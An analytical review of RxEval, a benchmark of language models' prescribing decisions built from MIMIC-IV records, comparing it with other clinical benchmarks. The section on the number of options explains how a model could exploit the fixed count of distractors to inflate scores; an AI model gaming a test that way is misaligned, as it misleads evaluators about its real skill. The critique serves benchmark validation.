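The developers counted errors only for allergies. Gemini 3 Flash chose a drug on the patient's allergy list in 70 questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 67. When the developers repeated these questions with the allergy list restated just before the answer, the models avoided the listed drugs in 117 of the 137 cases (85.4%). The developers conclude that most of these errors occurred because the models overlooked an allergy mentioned much earlier in a long text, not because they lacked information about which drugs to avoid.

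Other work also suggests that models have trouble picking out what matters in a long record. In *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025), models answered questions about patients better when given only the most relevant passages than when given the full notes.

However, the allergy test had no control. The developers didn't ask the questions again unchanged, or with a different part of the profile repeated, so some answers might have improved anyway. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) found that when models answered without reasoning, giving them the whole prompt twice significantly improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and worsened none. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition helped in 5 of 28 comparisons and hurt in one. If the two Gemini models answered with little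 or no reasoning, repeating any part of the question might have helped.

Putting the allergy list last also hints that it matters for the answer. This could make a model too cautious on questions it had previously answered correctly, but the developers didn't test for that. An answer also counted as "fixed" if the model avoided the drugs on the list, even if it chose other wrong ones.

The allergy test is still encouraging for anyone designing a system for real use, because software can easily place a patient's allergies next to the question or check the model's orders against them afterwards. It would be harder to correct a model that misjudges why a patient's blood pressure is high.

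### Removing the trajectory

The most informative experiment for RxEval's central claim is an ablation in which the developers removed one part of the question and measured how far GPT-5 Mini's score fell.

| What GPT-5 Mini received | Exact Match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile and trajectory | 42.7 | 76.5 | 72.3 | 71.3 |
| Profile only | 33.4 | 68.2 | 66.1 | 63.9 |
| Trajectory only | 33.2 | 69.3 | 64.8 | 62.9 |

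The developers correctly conclude that both the profile and the trajectory contribute. GPT-5 Mini got about 144 more questions exactly right with the trajectory than without it. But its score without the trajectory is surprisingly high. Random choice earns an F1 of 31.3, and the model scores 40.0 points above that with the full question and 32.6 points above it with the profile alone. It therefore keeps about four fifths of its margin over chance without any information about what happened in the hospital. Measured from the F1 of roughly 42 for choosing every option, it keeps about three quarters.

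This is odd because the test's developers kept only moments when an event in the hospital had prompted a new order. If every correct answer depended on such events, removing them should have lowered scores much more.

One explanation is that only one order per question has to depend on an event in the hospital, while the rest can be routine orders or home medicines. In the pneumonia case, the profile alone makes levofloxacin look reasonable and amoxicillin-clavulanate and gentamicin look unwise, while allopurinol, amlodipine and warfarin look like home medicines to continue. Choosing levofloxacin and those three gives an F1 of 0.75, better than the 0.57 for the answer at the start of this section. A model needs the trajectory mainly for warfarin and enoxaparin, because only the trajectory shows that the doctors had stopped warfarin and how slowly the patient's blood was still clotting.

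The profile may also contain hints from later in the stay, even if the extraction leaves out every event in the hospital. Whoever wrote the clinical note used for the profile may have already known the diagnosis and selected the symptoms relevant to it for the history of the illness.

Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much such texts help with diagnosis. Four language models chose among 50 groups of diagnoses for 1,053 emergency patients in MIMIC-IV. They were right 25.4% of the time when they read the patient's past medical history and what staff had recorded at triage, the first assessment on arrival. Accuracy rose to 39.7% with a language model's summary of the time before admission, written from the later notes, and to 45.3% with the history from the discharge summary. Deleting the names of diagnoses from all the texts did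 not change the gap.

Zhu and colleagues stress that this gap is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. A doctor in the emergency department also hears the patient's own account, which MIMIC doesn't record separately, so part of the extra information is legitimate. Their study was about diagnosis, but a good guess at the diagnosis helps a lot in choosing drugs, so similar hints could easily raise RxEval's profile-only score.

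The prescribed drugs themselves can also leak. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) notes that MIMIC's discharge summaries name them in the hospital course, medication lists and discharge plans. For that study, researchers used a language model to remove these passages and excluded stays that still revealed the answer. In RxEval, an error in extracting the home medicines from such a summary could put part of the answer into the patient's profile.

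Some of the remaining score may come from the answer options, and the developers report no test that gives the model only those options.

### Does RxEval measure reasoning over time?

The developers say that RxEval evaluates "temporal clinical reasoning" rather than simple recall of medical knowledge. The ablation doesn't refute this. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) examined a language task in which models could often guess the answer from half of the input. The researchers took 600 such examples and edited the other half of each input so that the correct answer changed. Models that saw the whole input usually changed their answer too, with about 75% accuracy in most groups of examples. GPT-5 Mini may likewise rely on the trajectory whenever it has one, even if it can do without it.

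But the drop without the trajectory doesn't prove the developers' claim either, because it shows that the trajectory matters, not how models use it. The trajectory could help just because it lists the drugs a patient already receives or includes the latest creatinine value. Reading those facts is important for safe prescribing, but it isn't reasoning about change. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates an even more basic problem by hiding half of a code for the answer in each of two parts of the input. Either part alone was useless, but a model with both could score perfectly without any real understanding.

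The ablation also covers only one model, and the developers don't report its results by phase. If the trajectory matters as they say, removing it should lower scores most on late questions.

A more direct test would keep the events and change their order. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) reports such a test on a neural network that predicts hospital admissions among older people. Researchers shuffled the events in about 63,000 patients' histories 50 times. Most measures of accuracy got worse, so the network used the order, although it missed fewer of the patients who were later admitted. One could shuffle the laboratory results in RxEval or keep only the latest value of each. If scores stayed the same, the questions would not require following a trend.

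Another approach is to change one fact about the patient and see whether the answer changes. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* because, they argue, a correct answer on a test like RxEval doesn't show that the patient's information led to it. They used published drug-safety rules to write 467 questions about invented patients. One rule is that older patients need a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol if their kidney function is below a certain level. Some questions change a detail, such as the kidney function, so that the rule starts or stops applying.

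Average accuracy across 28 models was 63.6% on the ordinary questions and 45.1% on those with a changed detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best but fell from 87.7% to 69.9%, and it answered both versions correctly in only 48.3% of the 89 matched pairs. Models had the most trouble dropping a warning that no longer applied. Their wrong answers to such questions mentioned the changed detail 85.6% of the time but often kept the same drug selection, so these mistakes can't be explained by overlooking the record.

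Part of the fall may come from the format, because the correct answer to a changed question can be "None of the above," and Bedi and colleagues found with MedQA that models tend to avoid that option. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that a model that chooses the right drug in one fixed case would adjust if the patient's condition changed.

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested how models adjust their estimates over time, using 2,000 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV. At several points in each stay, a model estimated the risk that the patient would need a breathing machine within 24 hours. When they made the breathing measurements worse or better, the main model, Qwen3-8B, usually moved its estimate in the right direction. But strong signs of worsening raised the estimate by 45 percentage points on average,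 while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by only 26.

The model's earlier estimates also had too much influence. With the patient's current data unchanged, raising the previous estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26 percentage points. In real hospital stays, including the model's own previous assessment made the next estimate less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. Seven other open models showed the same tendency. All eight were fairly small, and Qwen3-8B predicted who would need a ventilator only slightly better than chance, so stronger models may well do better. RxEval can't show whether they do, because every question starts from the decisions the doctors made, and the model never has to revise one of its own.

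## Whether RxEval's answer key and options measure prescribing

A high score on RxEval is evidence of prescribing skill only if the answer key is right and a model can't find the answers without reading about the patient. Exam benchmarks have to meet the same two conditions. In *RxEval*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) name only one limitation of their test, that some drugs in the Boston records aren't available in every country. Their published instructions and figures suggest several others, but nobody has yet measured how much these affect the scores.

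### The recorded order as the answer key

RxEval's answer key records what the patient's doctors ordered, which may not have been the best choice or even a safe one.

Prescribing errors are fairly common. *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors*, a study of British hospitals, found errors in 7.5% of 44,726 prescribed items and on 36% of patients' charts. Seniority made little difference. First-year doctors made errors in 7.4% of their items, and consultants, the most senior doctors, in 6.3%. The rate was higher in teaching hospitals (9.3%), and RxEval's data come from a teaching hospital.

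Other estimates vary widely, and none can be applied directly to Boston. *Improving feedback on junior doctors’ prescribing errors* reports errors in about 15% of medication orders at two hospital sites. *Medication errors in the Middle East countries*, a review, reports rates from 7.1% to 90.5% and cites a British study with a range of 0.3% to 39.1%. Some of this variation probably comes from different ways of counting errors. Error rates also depend on the ordering software. In the randomized user test in *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool*, 34 of 120 orders contained an error under current practice, compared with 8 of 120 with the new tool.

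As a rough guide, if 7.5% of RxEval's correct options were errors and these fell at random, about one question in seven would have an error in its key. At 15%, it would be more than one in four. The real figure is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster. The British charts had between nine and ten items each, so random errors would have affected about half of them, but only 36% had one. RxEval also used a language model to discard orders that the record didn't justify, but a model can often construct a plausible argument for a bad order.

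If the answer key contains a doctor's mistake, RxEval penalizes a model that avoids the mistake and rewards one that repeats it. A model also gets no credit for selecting a drug the doctors forgot, because that drug isn't in the key. It will normally be missing from the options too, since every distractor has to be clearly wrong. In *Improving feedback on junior doctors’ prescribing errors*, 22% of the errors were omissions, usually of a medicine the patient already took.

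### How often clinicians agree

Good clinicians often disagree about treatment, even when nobody has made an error. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, Xu, Most and colleagues (2024) had seven critical-care pharmacists review drug lists that four language models had written for seven intensive-care cases. Of the nine drugs on one of GPT-4's lists, the strictest pharmacist would have continued one and the most lenient seven. For a list of 17 drugs from GPT-3.5, the number they would have continued ranged from 7 to 15.

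When the pharmacists rejected drugs on GPT-4's lists, they cited a medication error 11 times, the lack of any reason for the drug 65 times, and room for better treatment 130 times. Most of their objections were about which treatment was better, and few were about outright mistakes. These were old models writing for very ill patients, so clinicians might agree more about the orders in RxEval, but nobody has tested this.

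RxEval requires distractors to be clearly wrong, so a model shouldn't lose points for choosing a good alternative to the doctor's drug. But it can still lose points for rejecting an order that other doctors would also have rejected.

### The physician check

A licensed physician reviewed 95 distractors from 19 questions and judged 92 clearly inappropriate, 3 debatable and none appropriate. This is good evidence that most of the distractors are wrong, but the sample is only about 1% of the roughly 7,700 in the test. Even though the physician found none appropriate, about 3% of all the distractors, or some 240, could plausibly be appropriate. If the three debatable ones came from different questions, they affected 3 of the 19 questions.

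The check didn't cover any correct options. A physician who believed that none of these patients needed another drug would have agreed with the developers on every distractor, so the result isn't evidence that the key is right. Because there was only one reviewer, the check also can't measure how often two physicians would agree.

Chen and colleagues also don't report how doctors score on RxEval. GPT-5 matched the key exactly on 48.7% of questions, but it isn't clear whether a good doctor from another hospital would do better.

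### Two disputable answers in the pneumonia case

The developers' invented patient with pneumonia shows how an answer key can be disputed. The key lists a 40 mg injection of enoxaparin, to prevent clots, as one of his four correct orders. But that morning his INR, a standardized measure of how slowly blood clots, was 2.3. The INR is about 1 in people who take no anti-clotting drugs, and doctors who prescribe warfarin for an irregular heartbeat usually aim for 2 to 3. So although his doctors stopped his warfarin two days earlier, he still has about as much protection against clots as they would want from it.

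The slow clotting that counts against warfarin in this question also counts against enoxaparin. According to the Apotex package insert (2019), doctors should stop drugs that may increase the risk of bleeding before starting enoxaparin, or else monitor the patient closely. For patients who aren't having surgery, the manufacturer's label, Sanofi-Aventis' *ENOXAPARIN SODIUM injection, for subcutaneous and intravenous use* (2026), indicates preventive use in those with "severely restricted mobility during acute illness." The record doesn't mention this patient's mobility, and his heparin order from the first day is still open. A doctor could defend enoxaparin because the INR is falling and he will soon need other protection against clots, but waiting another day would be at least as easy to defend.

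The key also includes 750 mg of levofloxacin, although his creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL shows that his kidneys work poorly. The correct schedule depends on his creatinine clearance, an estimate of the volume of blood his kidneys clear of creatinine each minute. The 2018 US label, FDA's *LEVAQUIN (levofloxacin) tablets, for oral use*, gives 750 mg every 24 hours for a clearance of at least 50 mL/min, but every 48 hours for 20 to 49 mL/min.

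The usual formula for a man is:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine)

For this patient, the formula gives a clearance of (72 × weight) ÷ (72 × 1.9), or about 0.53 × weight. The record gives a body mass index of 34 but no weight. If he is 1.75 meters tall, he weighs about 104 kg and his clearance is about 55. Doctors often use a lower, adjusted weight for obese patients, here about 84 kg, which would give a clearance of about 44 and lead to a different dosing schedule.

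The first 750 mg tablet is right on either schedule. The timing of the next one is in doubt, but RxEval's options don't include timing. The 40 mg dose of enoxaparin also needs no reduction at these values. The label text in NDCList's *Enoxaparin Sodium Injection* recommends a lower dose only when clearance is below 30, though it advises watching all patients with weak kidneys for bleeding.

A doctor could have other reasons to hesitate over levofloxacin. The FDA label advises against combining it with drugs that prolong the QT interval, part of the heart's electrical cycle, because the combination can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. Azithromycin is one such drug, and the patient still has an open order for azithromycin tablets. The label also warns of a higher risk of tendon rupture after age 60, and the patient is 68. Another doctor might have continued ceftriaxone, which the patient had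 already received for two days.

A cautious model that left out enoxaparin and chose the other three orders in the key would score 0 on Exact Match and 0.86 on F1. The developers wrote this case to resemble the real ones, and at least one of the four answers in its key is doubtful. Because the case is invented, it can't show how often the real keys are disputable.

### Dose and route

RxEval's options show a dose and a route, but a model can usually ignore both because picking the right drug also selects the right dose and route. The instructions for writing distractors forbid reusing a correct drug, and the developers exclude any moment at which the same drug name appears twice. A model therefore never has to choose between 40 mg and 100 mg of enoxaparin, or between a tablet and an infusion of the same antibiotic.

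The dose may still provide some information. Methotrexate, for example, treats rheumatoid arthritis at low oral doses and cancer at high intravenous doses, so a reader can infer from the dose what the order is for. But the suggested strategies for distractors all concern the choice or timing of a drug, not its dose. This is a serious gap in a test of prescribing, because wrong doses made up 22% of all errors in *Improving feedback on junior doctors’ prescribing errors*, as many as omissions.

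### The number of options

RxEval's prompt doesn't give the number of correct orders, but a model could work it out by subtracting five from the number of options, because the developers add five distractors to each question. The pneumonia question, for example, has nine options and four correct orders. A few questions must have fewer than five distractors, because the shortest has only five options and every key contains at least one order. But these exceptions must be rare, because questions average 7.03 options and 2.03 correct orders.

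The table shows what someone with no medical knowledge could do with this pattern.

| Correct orders | Options | F1 for choosing every option | Chance of an exact match for a guesser who knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.29 | 1 in 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.44 | 1 in 21 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.55 | 1 in 56 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.62 | 1 in 126 |
| 7 | 12 | 0.74 | 1 in 792 |

Questions with one correct order make up 55.1% of the test. Getting a sixth of them right gives an overall Exact Match of about 9%, compared with 1.1% for the random baseline. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-72B scored 9.8% and 9.9%.

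The models in the published results don't seem to have used the rule. They were given no worked examples to learn it from, and Gemini 3 Flash often chose too many options, which the rule would have prevented. But the method is now public, so anyone could add the rule to a prompt. A model trained on RxEval questions could also learn it without anyone intending this.

A model that chooses every option would have an F1 of about 40 on RxEval's scale. With k correct orders and five distractors, its precision is k/(k + 5) and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2k/(2k + 5). Questions with one correct order contribute 0.551 × 0.29 ≈ 0.16 to the average. The rest have 3.3 correct orders on average and an F1 of perhaps 0.54, so they contribute 0.449 × 0.54 ≈ 0.24, for a total of 0.40. The exact figure depends on how many questions have two, three or more correct orders, but it can't be much above 41. The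 earlier estimate of 42 was slightly less exact because it used only the average share of correct options.

Choosing every option earns the highest F1 when the answer key is long. On a question with seven correct orders among twelve options, it earns 0.74. F1 is therefore least able to detect overprescribing in the patients who receive the most new drugs at once.

### GPT-5 as author and test-taker

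Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series wrote and checked the distractors, and the developers then tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.4 on the finished questions. This could favor those models. For example, GPT-5 might wrongly classify a drug as unsafe for a patient and offer it as a distractor, and a checker from the same series might make the same error and approve it. GPT-5 would then gain credit for avoiding the drug, while a model that correctly classified it as safe and chose it would lose points.

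The results are compatible with such an advantage but don't prove it. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 had the highest precision of all 16 models, so they were the best at avoiding wrong options written by their own family of models. But they also found fewer of the correct orders than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they may just be more cautious. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored so closely on Exact Match that a small bias could decide which one ranks higher.

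### Tests with the options alone

A partial-input baseline tests a model on only part of each test item. If the model still scores well, it can't have needed the missing part for those answers. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models, including Llama 2 and Mixtral, the four options but no question from three general benchmarks. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common letter, with a largest gain of 33 percentage points.

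To find the reason, Balepur and colleagues first tested for memorization. They showed models a question with four identical copies of the correct answer, so that only a model that had memorized the letter could choose the right one. The models hardly ever beat the baseline. On two of the three benchmarks, models did worse when they judged each option separately, so they must have gained something from comparing the options.

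RxEval's developers check each distractor individually, which can miss clues that appear only when a model sees all the options together. Each distractor is also designed around a particular correct drug, so when a question has only one correct order, all five wrong options are variations on it. A model may then do well by guessing the drug most closely related to the others.

Models might also recognize the correct answers by their style. The highest accuracy without the question, 58.5%, was on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark. It was the only one of the three with correct answers written by people and wrong answers written by a model, and Balepur and colleagues suspect that models could tell the two apart. RxEval similarly combines hospital orders with distractors written by a model. The developers keep the hospital's drug names, which can have unusual capitals, such as "CefTRIAXone,"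 while the distractor instructions ask for the drug name only. The options in the pneumonia case show no obvious difference in style, so the developers may have made the names uniform.

It isn't always a flaw when a model answers correctly without seeing the question. Balepur and colleagues had models guess the missing question from the options and then answer it. They examined 43 cases in which Llama 2 guessed a question that one of the options could answer and then chose the right option. In 42% of them, the guess had the same meaning as the original question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that reasoning models can also answer correctly from the options alone, and argues that working out a missing question takes real skill. Other strategies are shallower, such as one model's choice of the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. That strategy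 stopped working once the researchers made the options more alike.

This defense is weaker for RxEval because Chen and colleagues say that their distractors make patient-specific reasoning necessary. A model that sees three antibiotics in the options and infers an infection shows medical knowledge, but it cannot learn the patient's allergy or kidney function from the options.

RxEval removed the profile and the trajectory one at a time but never both, so it doesn't show how well a model scores with the options alone. GPT-5 Mini scored an F1 of 63.9 with the profile and the options. If it scored about 40 with the options alone, no better than choosing every option, the profile would account for most of its success. A score of 60 would mean that the model could find many answers without any patient information.

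### Possible repairs

Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for two reasons. Several drugs are often acceptable, such as metoprolol or carvedilol for heart failure, so a test that compared a model's own suggestion with the doctor's order would mark good answers wrong. Drug names also vary by abbreviation and formulation, which makes automatic matching unreliable.

The naming problem is manageable because the software that Ma and colleagues used can already match free-text answers to drug codes, though the codes don't include the dose. Acceptable alternatives to the doctor's choice are harder to handle, and multiple choice avoids them only by leaving them out of the options. RxEval therefore tests whether a model recognizes the doctor's choice among worse ones, which doesn't show whether the model would have thought of a good drug itself.

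The easiest improvements need no new questions. The developers could run every model with the options alone, and again with the patient's record but without doses and routes. If hiding the doses didn't change the scores, RxEval would be a test only of choosing drugs. They could also publish the score for selecting every option alongside the random baseline, and add a measure that penalizes dangerous choices more than harmless ones.

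Fixing the other faults requires new options. The number of distractors should vary independently of the number of correct orders, and some questions should have no correct order. Models from several companies could write the distractors, which would show whether each model does better on distractors from its own family. To test dosing, the developers could list the correct drug twice, for example levofloxacin 750 mg every 24 hours and every 48 hours, for a patient whose creatinine clearance is well below 50 mL/min. They would have to pick cases where the correct dose is clear from the drug's label, because the dose in the record may be wrong.

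The answer key would take the most work to repair. Clinicians who don't know what the doctors ordered could label each option as needed, acceptable or wrong, and a model would not lose points for choosing or omitting an acceptable drug. Some other record-based benchmarks already use expert panels or guidelines for their keys. For a sample of 300 RxEval questions, three clinicians would have to make about 6,300 judgments and read 300 long records each. This would also show how often clinicians agree with one another and what score a good doctor gets.

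## Other tests built from patient records

RxEval shows a model a patient's record up to the moment of an order, has it choose from a list, and counts the doctor's order as correct. Other tests use similar records but differ in what the model sees and when, what it must produce, and who decides what is correct. These differences determine which parts of prescribing each test can measure and how its score can mislead.

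### MR-Bench: finding the missing drug

*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduced MR-Bench in April. It uses 1,000 admissions from MIMIC-IV, the same database as RxEval, with 250 from each of four periods to cover changes in practice over time. In the medication task, the model sees an incomplete list of the patient's prescriptions and has to choose what is missing from the list, given eight options. In the procedure task, it picks the procedures the patient had during the stay.

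Ren and colleagues wanted to give the model roughly the information a doctor has early in a stay, so they used GPT-4o to extract the history of the illness, earlier illnesses, allergies and medicines at admission from the notes. But, like GAMENet, the model also receives diagnoses that the hospital coded only at discharge, and it never has to follow a patient from one day to the next. The options are drugs rather than full medication orders.

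The distractors in the medication task are a weak point. Where possible, the developers chose drugs with a known interaction with the correct drug. An interaction is a reason not to give the two drugs together, but it doesn't show which one the patient needs. The other distractors come from the general pool of drugs, and some may also suit the patient.

GPT-5 had the highest average across the two tasks, 64.1%. It scored 73.8% on procedures but 54.4% on medication, slightly below Gemini 3.0 Pro's 55.0%. Some of the roughly 45% of medication answers marked wrong may be acceptable prescribing. Procedures are probably easier because the distractors come from other patients and often don't fit the diagnoses.

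Ren and colleagues also tested small models on a five-option version of MedQA. The table lists three general models, each followed by a version with extra medical training.

| Model | MedQA | MR-Bench medication | MR-Bench procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2% | 21.3% | 59.5% |
| m1-7B-23K (medical) | 71.9% | 20.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.2% | 23.7% | 50.4% |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 59.7% | 21.4% | 32.4% |
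| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8% | 15.3% | 41.6% |
| BioMed-R1-8B (medical) | 76.9% | 24.2% | 55.2% |

Ren and colleagues go too far in calling the divergence between exam results and MR-Bench systematic. They base this on models such as m1 and MedGemma, which improved on MedQA and got worse on hospital cases, but m1's fall is small enough to be chance and most of MedGemma's is on procedures. All nine medical models built on Llama improved on both tests. However, BioMed-R1 gained only nine points on choosing drugs, compared with 25 on MedQA.

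### EHRBench: questions checked against the literature

Xie, Han and colleagues (2026) set out to build a very large test without having anyone write questions. Their test, *EHRBench*, has 960,067 questions from MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and a private database from Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. It has far fewer separate problems, because the questions come from 62,786 templates, each with up to 16 versions that differ in wording, format or number of options.

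To make a template, a small medical language model reads the coded events of a hospital stay and proposes a link between two of them, such as high blood sugar and insulin. Software then checks the link against SemMedDB, a database of medical relations that another program extracted from research abstracts. It keeps the link only if the database supports it and contains nothing that contradicts it. This filter is strict, and most of the 465,748 proposed links failed. Xie and colleagues examined 225 of the rejected links by hand and found about 24% of them plausible.

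In one example, the patient has high blood sugar and has had a tracheostomy (an opening in the windpipe). The model must choose the treatment from insulin, magnesium sulfate, ceftriaxone and furosemide. Each question mentions only three events from the record, so the model has no long history to search. In this respect EHRBench is more like MedQA than like RxEval, even though its patients are real.

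The checks also remove the most tempting wrong answers. They discard a distractor if the literature links it to one of the patient's listed conditions, since it might be a second correct answer. EHRBench would probably discard amoxicillin-clavulanate, the tempting wrong answer for RxEval's pneumonia patient, because it is a normal treatment for pneumonia. Someone can reject the remaining distractors just by knowing what each drug is for.

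This may explain why treatment is the easiest of EHRBench's three tasks. Average accuracy over 31 models was 69.3% for treatment, 55.0% for naming another diagnosis from the same stay and 46.7% for predicting a diagnosis at the next stay. GPT-5.2 had the highest overall score (70.9%), and GPT-5 had the highest treatment score (80.5%). Xie and colleagues give a similar explanation, that drug labels and guidelines state directly which drug treats which condition. Scores for the next stay are low for a different reason, since nobody can fully predict a patient's next illness from three past events.

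Average accuracy was 57.7% on questions from MIMIC-IV and 55.5% on questions from the private Emory data, so prior exposure to MIMIC probably explains little of the models' success. The main results include no MedQA scores, but like MR-Bench's, they show that extra medical training doesn't reliably help. For example, m1-32B-1K scored 63.2%, slightly less than the 65.0% scored by Qwen2.5-32B, the general model it was built on.

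### ClinicalMC: several stages of one admission

*CLINICALMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) tests how a model performs when it must continue a case from its own earlier decisions, which RxEval never requires. The model first chooses a hospital department, then recommends tests, makes a diagnosis and plans treatment. At each later stage it recommends tests, reassesses the patient and revises the plan, and at the end it gives a final diagnosis.

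The 1,275 Chinese cases come from hospital records and average 3.4 stages. The 5,804 English cases average 5.1 stages, but they come from published case reports, which GPT-4o rewrote to look like hospital records. GPT-4o also drafted the first treatment plan in both languages. Medical students checked the drafts, and doctors reviewed a sample. The developers removed patients who died and English cases without improvement, so the test provides little information about care that fails.

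In the static version of the test, the model receives the correct answers to all earlier steps. Mixtral-8x22B had the best average on the English cases, at 49.8%, and Qwen3-Next-80B had the best on the Chinese cases, at 48.2%. The models tested did not include the strongest of 2026, and the main results include no comparison with MedQA.

In the dynamic version, a model works from its own earlier answers, and one error invalidates everything after it. On a sample of 100 English cases, Mixtral's average dropped to 36.8% and its score for the final diagnosis from 87.8% to 24.8%. Much of the drop comes from the rule about errors, whereas on a real ward a new test result might reveal a wrong diagnosis before discharge. The three models tested on Chinese cases scored slightly higher in the dynamic version, which Hou and colleagues attribute to shorter and simpler histories.

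ClinicalMC breaks each treatment plan into separate items and measures their overlap with the answer key, much like the Jaccard score in RxEval. The scores are very low, with no model averaging more than 13.2% on the first plan for English cases, or more than 10.1% on later plans. Yet experienced doctors who graded the models' decisions on 50 English cases gave GPT-4o-mini 8.6 points out of 10, although its overlap on the first plan was only 11.6%. The doctors graded diagnostic reasoning as well as treatment, but the contrast suggests that many of the plans were reasonable even though they differed from the key.

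The human comparison is hard to interpret. One medical student answered 100 English cases and scored 92.1% on the later treatment plans. Two competent doctors working independently would rarely write plans that similar, so skill alone can hardly explain the gap between the student and the models. The student may have worked under different conditions, or the student's wording may have been scored more generously.

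### When the model has to ask

In all the tests described so far, someone else has decided which examinations to do by the time the model chooses a treatment. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2024) introduced tests on hospital records that leave this decision to the model. Its benchmark, MIMIC-CDM, contains 2,400 MIMIC-IV patients, each with one of four common abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. The model starts with the patient's history and requests examinations, laboratory tests and scans until it is ready to give a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The open models of the time diagnosed less accurately than doctors and often didn't follow guidelines.

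Those results are now out of date. With Claude Sonnet 5, the MIRA-v2 system nearly matched the documented care for similar conditions, though only on broad categories of treatment.

The best-known recent results are from Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and decide which test to order next. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a study of the system published in Science in October. MAI-DxO and a group of physicians each worked through simulated cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. On very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO found the diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

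*"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, describes 304 journal cases and a second set that used data from US emergency admissions. The physicians were internists and generalists. The technology site TechCrunch, cited in the report, objected that hospitals would give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. This objection weakens the comparison more for the journal cases than for the emergency cases, where generalists do much of the work.

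MAI-DxO's results are strong evidence that AI can do more than answer questions in which someone has already gathered the facts. They don't show whether it can prescribe, because the benchmark scores diagnoses. The simulation counts the monetary cost of a wrong test but not the harm from a wrong drug. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the study did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is planning research with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital where the MIMIC records come from.

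A model can also work poorly and still reach the correct final diagnosis. *DDx-TRACE* (2026) gives models a short history from a published case of brain or spine disease and lets them request one scan at a time. Physicians had labeled each scan as essential, optional or unnecessary. Some models guessed a plausible diagnosis without requesting the essential scans, while others requested the right scans and misread them. A prescribing test could similarly check whether a model looks at kidney function before choosing a dose.

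### NOHARM: experts who grade harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the repair suggested for RxEval's answer key. Its 100 cases, selected from ten specialties, are based on written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists. The team altered personal details to protect the patients. Specialists also approved ten variants of each case, with changes that shouldn't affect the advice, such as adding an unrelated past illness.

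The model reads the case and writes its advice without seeing a list of options. To build the answer key, Wu and colleagues had eight language models suggest good and bad actions, which doctors condensed into 4,249 options. An option can be a full order, such as nitrofurantoin 100 mg by mouth twice a day for five days. Three physicians, including at least two specialists, then rated every option from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings.

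Options rated 7 to 9 are appropriate, and omitting them can harm the patient. Options rated 1 to 3 are inappropriate, and recommending them can do harm. Experts consider options with middle ratings uncertain, so neither recommending nor omitting them counts as a harm. The main score is a version of F1 that weights a severe error 24 times as heavily as a mild one, whereas RxEval's F1 treats all wrong choices alike.

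One published example, unlike any question in RxEval, concerns a woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue. GPT-5.5's answer was to hold the dose and consult her cancer doctor and an allergy specialist, and the grader found no errors in it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer, which Wu and colleagues present as weaker, was to go ahead with a slower infusion and preventive medicines.

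The main models and four clinical search tools gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing would have carried that potential in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical search tools did better than the general models. All the models also did worse on the variants, so irrelevant details affected their advice.

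These percentages describe the potential harm if someone followed the advice exactly and did nothing else. Many omissions involved counseling or follow-up, which a doctor might well add without being told. The cases come from outpatient care, so the harm rates don't apply to hospital wards. But the finding about omissions matters for RxEval, which can't detect a model's failure to come up with a necessary drug.

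### How each kind of answer key fails

An answer key taken from patient records repeats whatever the doctors did, including their mistakes and local habits. Recorded diagnoses, as in MIMIC-CDM, are usually a safer key than recorded drugs, as in MR-Bench and RxEval. Surgery or a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis of appendicitis, but nothing in the record confirms that levofloxacin was the best antibiotic.

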